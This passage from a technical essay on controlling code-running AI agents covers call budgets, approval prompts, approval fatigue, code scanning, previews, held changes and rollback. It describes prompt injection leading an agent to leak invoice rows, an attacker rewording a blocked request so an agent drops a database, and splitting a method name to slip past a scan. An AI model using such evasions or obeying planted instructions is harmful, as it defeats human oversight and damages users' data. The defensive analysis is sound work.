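A token budget would be almost useless against the faulty mail program. The model would use nearly the same number of tokens whether the program deletes 900 messages or 12,000, because the code is the same and the model receives only a short result either way. A limit on calls to outside services would detect the difference, as would a separate limit for each tool. Ye and Tan set one such limit in their research task, allowing one agent at most six web searches.

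### When one call is enough

Budgets work best when each call can do only a little harm. A program can copy 500 private messages into the body of one outgoing message, so even a budget of one send allows the entire leak. Here *L* is almost the whole possible loss, so a small *B* does little to limit it. Limiting the length of `body` reduces *L*, but a short message can still contain a password.

A limit on the number of messages helps more if each message can carry only "yes" or "no". Twenty such messages can reveal the contract price, while five leave about 33,000 possible prices. This calculation holds only if the host also controls the other ways a message can carry information, such as its timing and recipient.

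### Honest bulk work

A budget of 100 deletions would stop the faulty loop after 100 messages, but it would also stop the legitimate newsletter job with 800 left to delete. The employee could split the job into nine tasks or raise the limit. If this happens often, the employee will probably choose a much higher limit, and the budget will then offer little protection.

No fixed limit on deletions suits an agent whose legitimate jobs range from one deletion to the 12,000 needed to empty a departing employee's mailbox. Budgets also can't catch some faults, like the one in the program that pages through a list while deleting from it, because the faulty program makes no more calls than the intended work requires.

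### Stopping partway

If the budget runs out during the newsletter job, the employee can finish it later. Stopping partway through other jobs can do damage. Suppose an agent has to replace 600 calendar entries, and its program deletes each old entry and then creates a new one. If the budgets allow 1,000 deletions but only 500 creations, the program deletes the 501st entry and can't replace it.

The host can avoid this by reserving the deletion and the creation together before it allows either. More generally, it can let the program reserve everything it needs before it changes anything. The calendar program would request 600 creations, and the host would refuse while all the old entries were still in place. The faulty mail program would request 12,000 deletions, and the host would refuse before any messages were lost. A program that requested too few calls would only restrict itself, as long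 as the host still counted each call.

This works when the program can calculate in advance how many changes it will make. If that number depends on the results of earlier changes, the job may still stop partway. Bhardwaj and colleagues reserve part of the budget so that after a forced stop the agent can still write a note for whoever takes over. After an interrupted cleanup, the employee would need the ids of the deleted messages to restore any of them, and the host's log could supply those ids.

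## Approval, undo and keeping writes out of loops

The most direct way to stop a loop from emptying a mailbox is to keep `mail.delete` out of programs, which can still search, filter and count. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to use direct calls by default for writes and approval-sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". In its sample instructions, it tells the model not to perform actions with side effects from a program. OpenAI also tells developers to require approval before high-impact actions, whether the model or a program makes the call.

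### What direct writes cost

Under this advice, a program finds the 900 newsletters and returns their ids, and the model then requests 900 deletions. If each request takes about 30 tokens, the model writes 27,000 tokens to do the work of a three-line loop. It might also miscopy an id.

In return, the model sees the search result before anything is lost. The program with the undefined filter would return 12,000 ids, and the model, or a person watching, might notice that this is too many newsletters. Even if neither did, the model would need about 360,000 tokens to request every deletion, so someone would have time to interrupt it.

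Direct calls add much less overhead for sending, because an office agent rarely has to send hundreds of messages. If `mail.send` is direct, the confidential contract has to pass through the model on its way to Dana, and the model might notice that it's the wrong document. But a label tracker can't follow text through a model, so a host that tracks labels has a reason to keep sending inside programs.

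The advice therefore suits writes that come a few at a time. For bulk work, the developer needs either an approval that works inside a program or a different binding.

### How Cloudflare pauses a program

In Cloudflare's system, a developer can mark a method with `requiresApproval: true`. When the program reaches that method, the runtime records the call as pending and aborts the program. The application can then show a person the method and its arguments.

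If the person approves, the runtime reruns the same code from the beginning. Calls that have already run return their recorded results instead of running again. The approved call then runs, and the program continues until it finishes or reaches another call that needs approval. Because the runtime stores its records, the person can take hours to answer.

The second pass must make the same calls in the same order with the same arguments, or the runtime ends the execution with an error. This ties the approval to the exact call the person saw. A program therefore can't safely use the current time or a random number in a call unless it records the value in a special step. Cloudflare tells developers to avoid parallel calls in programs that might pause, since the calls could arrive in a different order the second time.

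Suppose `mail.delete` needs approval and the program deletes 900 newsletters in a loop.

| Pass | Replayed from the record | Executed | Stops before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | the search | deletion 1 |
| 2 | the search | deletion 1 | deletion 2 |
| 3 | the search and deletion 1 | deletion 2 | deletion 3 |
| 901 | the search and deletions 1 to 899 | deletion 900 | (the program ends) |

The employee has to answer 900 prompts. The runtime replays 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 899 = 404,550 deletion results and replays the search 900 times. The computer can probably handle this load, because replaying a result doesn't call the mail service. The prompts are a bigger problem for the employee, because each one shows only `mail.delete` and an id unless the application looks up the message.

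A newer Cloudflare package lets a function pause a run while it waits for a decision. The run continues once the application answers all pending calls, so an application could show several together. In Cloudflare's sample code, a loop answers every pending call with `approved: true`. The sample only demonstrates the interface, but an application that copied it would approve all 12,000 deletions without asking anyone.

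### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless.

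In a controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, and people protecting their own work might do better. Still, it is harder to pay attention to 900 nearly identical prompts than to 50 varied ones.

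Many people avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of agent users, 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A host that grants wider permissions after a long series of approvals could be doing so because the user has stopped paying attention.

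Fatigue matters more when the mistakes come late in the run. If the faulty program deletes the 12,000 messages in random order, more than nine in ten are not newsletters, so an employee who can see the subject lines would probably catch the fault within the first few prompts. But if the search returned 880 newsletters followed by 20 invoices, the invoices would come up when the employee was paying least attention.

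A classifier can review actions without fatigue, but it needs information about their scale. Claude Code's classifier once stopped an attempt inside Anthropic to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. The scale was much easier to recognize there than in a single call such as `mail.delete(17)`.

### Approving calls, code or effects

Claude Code users reject 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may consider plans more carefully than individual requests, but they may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

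For the newsletter job, the host could ask about each call, the program's source code, or the computed effects of the whole job.

| The employee approves | Prompts | Correct program | Program with the undefined filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| each call | one per deletion | a message id | a message id |
| the source code | 1 | a search and a loop | a search and a loop, with one wrong field name |
| the computed effects | 1 | "Delete 900 messages from news@example.com" | "Delete 12,000 messages from 1,400 senders" |

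Approving the source code takes only one prompt, but few office workers read JavaScript, and even a programmer could miss that the code stores `from` and looks up `sender`. The code also doesn't show how many messages are involved, because that depends on the search. It does show how data moves. A reviewer of the program that emailed Dana could see that it puts `message.text` into the outgoing mail, but couldn't see that the message contains a contract.

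Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, found the same weakness in approval prompts for shell commands. They analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing file access. In 31, one cause was a prompt that showed a command without its effects. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line.

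The host should compute the list of effects shown in the approval request from the ids the program has selected. If the model writes the list instead, it will describe the intended action, and the employee will read "delete 900 old newsletters" even if the program is about to delete everything.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people decide better when an approval prompt shows an action's effects. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, using one of four kinds of prompt.

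| The prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| the exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| the same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Stating the combined effect didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two prompts.

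Half of the requests in the study were harmful, and no participant answered enough prompts to become very tired, so real users might approve more. Even at 16.3 seconds each, 900 prompts would take more than four hours, so a careful summary is practical only if the user can approve or reject the whole job at once.

### Scanning the code for binding names

A host can decide when to ask for approval by scanning the program before it runs. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check in IBM's open-source agent CUGA. After the model writes code, CUGA scans it for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds one, it waits for a person to approve. In the demonstration, an attacker rewords a blocked request to delete every contact in a customer database. The agent writes code to drop the database, and the scan stops the code before it runs.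 The paper's benchmark results measure how many tasks the agent completes, so they don't show how well people judge approval requests.

A scan of the office agent's programs would find `mail.delete` once in the newsletter program and once in the program with the undefined filter, however many times the loop runs. A more thorough scan could report that the call is inside a loop, but not how many times it will repeat, because that depends on `ids.length`, which has no value until the search returns. A scan can also trigger an unnecessary approval request when the call is in a branch that never runs.

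A program can also avoid writing the name in full. In JavaScript, `mail["del" + "ete"](id)` calls `mail.delete`, but a simple text search would miss it. The host would still receive the call when it left the sandbox, so a scan should supplement the host's check rather than replace it.

### Permissions that clients lose

*DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a format for listing web service operations that agents call from programs. The paper acknowledges a drawback for the client, the application in which a person uses the agent. When each operation is a separate tool, the client can inspect every call and set a permission for each tool. With DADL, the client has only two tools, `search` to find operations and `execute` to run code.

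A user of such a client can't ask it to allow `mail.search` and always confirm `mail.delete`. They can only confirm every program or none, and choosing "always allow" for `execute` would also allow deletions and outgoing mail. Cloudflare's single `codemode` tool creates the same problem for any client that has access only to the outer call. Approval screens and logs have to cover the individual calls inside the program.

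The runtime that executes the code can restore some of this control. Dunkel's runtime parses the program to find the operations it calls, then checks each call against the user's role and a label such as `read` or `dangerous` before sending the request. A reviewer can see in the file every web address that its tools can reach. The number of calls a program makes depends on its inputs, so the runtime also caps the calls in each execution.

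A developer could offer every operation as a separate tool again, but the model would have to read all the descriptions. Descriptions of the 1,833 tools in the DADL registry take up about 142,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for the two general tools. Separating only the few dangerous operations would add little to those 1,000 tokens, and the client could then ask for approval of those operations by name.

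### Stated counts and previews

A bulk delete can require the caller to state how many messages it expects to remove:

```js
await mail.deleteMatching("from:news@example.com", { expected: 900 });
```

The host runs the query, counts the matches and refuses the deletion unless there are exactly 900. An empty query would match 12,000 messages and fail. As with a budget, the expected number has to come from the user, or from a model or person who has seen the search result and found it plausible. If the program took the number from its own search, `expected: ids.length` would let all 12,000 deletions through.

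A correct count also doesn't guarantee the right messages, as the program that deletes while paging through a list shows.

A preview followed by a commit gives the employee more to check. The program calls `mail.previewDelete(query)`, which deletes nothing and returns a summary:

```js
{ plan: "p7", count: 900, senders: ["news@example.com"],
  oldest: "2019-03-02", newest: "2025-11-30" }
```

The host saves the 900 ids under the name `p7`. The model then makes one direct call, `mail.commitDelete("p7")`, and the host shows the employee the summary and perhaps a few subject lines before it carries out the plan. The host deletes only the saved ids, so newsletters that arrive after the preview are kept. Each plan should work only once and should expire, so that nobody commits a forgotten one later.

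This keeps the write out of the loop while still allowing the bulk job, and it needs one approval prompt instead of 900. Like any bulk delete, it helps little if programs can still call `mail.delete` freely.

### Holding changes until someone reviews them

Zhong and colleagues apply a similar idea to every change an agent makes to files. Their file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent deletes or edits a file, YoloFS records the change and leaves the original unchanged. The agent continues working as if the change had happened. At the end, the user reviews the net changes and commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit its own work.

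YoloFS also shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. It was tested with 11 routine commands that had hidden destructive effects, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code alone let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, including one where a deployment script deleted the source folder, it accepted the changes as normal, but a user could still have discarded them.

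On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it completed about the same share of the tasks either way. The projects with hidden damage contained at most 41 lines of code, so reviewing a large project would be harder. The tests did not measure how carefully people read the final list.

Holding changes is harder for a mailbox on someone else's server. Once a program has "deleted" message 17, later searches must omit it, or the program may behave differently than it would in a real run. YoloFS can do the same for files because every file operation goes through it. A mail host would have to correct each search result itself, including counts and page boundaries.

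### Soft deletion

Soft deletion, which moves a message to the trash instead of destroying it, is much easier to provide. The employee's mail service keeps its trash for 30 days, which is too short to restore 12,000 messages by hand. But with a `mail.restore(id)` binding and the host's log of deleted ids, a program could restore them in roughly the time it took to delete them. The employee wouldn't have to sort them first, because the program could restore everything and then delete the 900 newsletters again.

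Soft deletion works only if programs cannot empty the trash and somebody notices the loss within 30 days. It is also wrong for some jobs. An employee destroying personal records doesn't want copies left in the trash, so permanent deletion still needs a separate binding with its own approval.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action. For example, a prompt could read "Move 900 messages to the trash, recoverable until 4 January" or "Permanently delete 900 messages". Among the reports of damage where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the loss was recoverable, 40 percent described a loss that was at least partly permanent, and another 29 percent described one that took substantial work to repair.

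### Rollback as compensation

Suppose the employee approves 300 deletions one by one, then sees an invoice and rejects the next deletion. In Cloudflare's system, the rejection ends the program but doesn't undo the 300 deletions. The application has to request a rollback separately.

Rollback goes through the completed calls in reverse order and runs the `revert` function for each method that has one. In Cloudflare's example, the `revert` function for `notes.createNote` deletes the note that the call created. The developer could write one for `mail.delete` that takes the message out of the trash, which is possible only because `mail.delete` moved the message there instead of permanently deleting it.

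Undoing a completed write is compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the earlier one. A database transaction can hide its changes from everyone else until it is complete, but other people and programs can act on a completed write before it is undone. If an email is deleted and later restored, a colleague's program may have searched for it in between and found nothing. Someone may also have edited a record in the meantime, and restoring the old version would erase the edit.

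Rollback can also leave many of an execution's effects in place. The runtime skips methods without a `revert` function, and if one reversal fails, it continues with the others and reports the failure. It marks the execution `rolled_back` if it has reversed at least one call, so an execution could get that status when one deletion was reversed but 40 messages stayed sent. By default, Cloudflare keeps the records of only about 50 finished executions, and an application can't roll back an execution whose record is gone.

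A `revert` function can't take the contract out of Dana's mailbox. The agent could send a second message asking Dana to delete it, but Dana may already have read it. For the same reason, YoloFS asks the user before an agent first reads a file outside the project, instead of relying on undo.

The host can delay a message, however. It could hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, or until the program has finished and the employee has looked at the list of recipients. In the job that stopped at the thirteenth contractor, the first twelve notes would still be in the outbox. The host could discard them, so a second attempt would not send anyone the same note twice.
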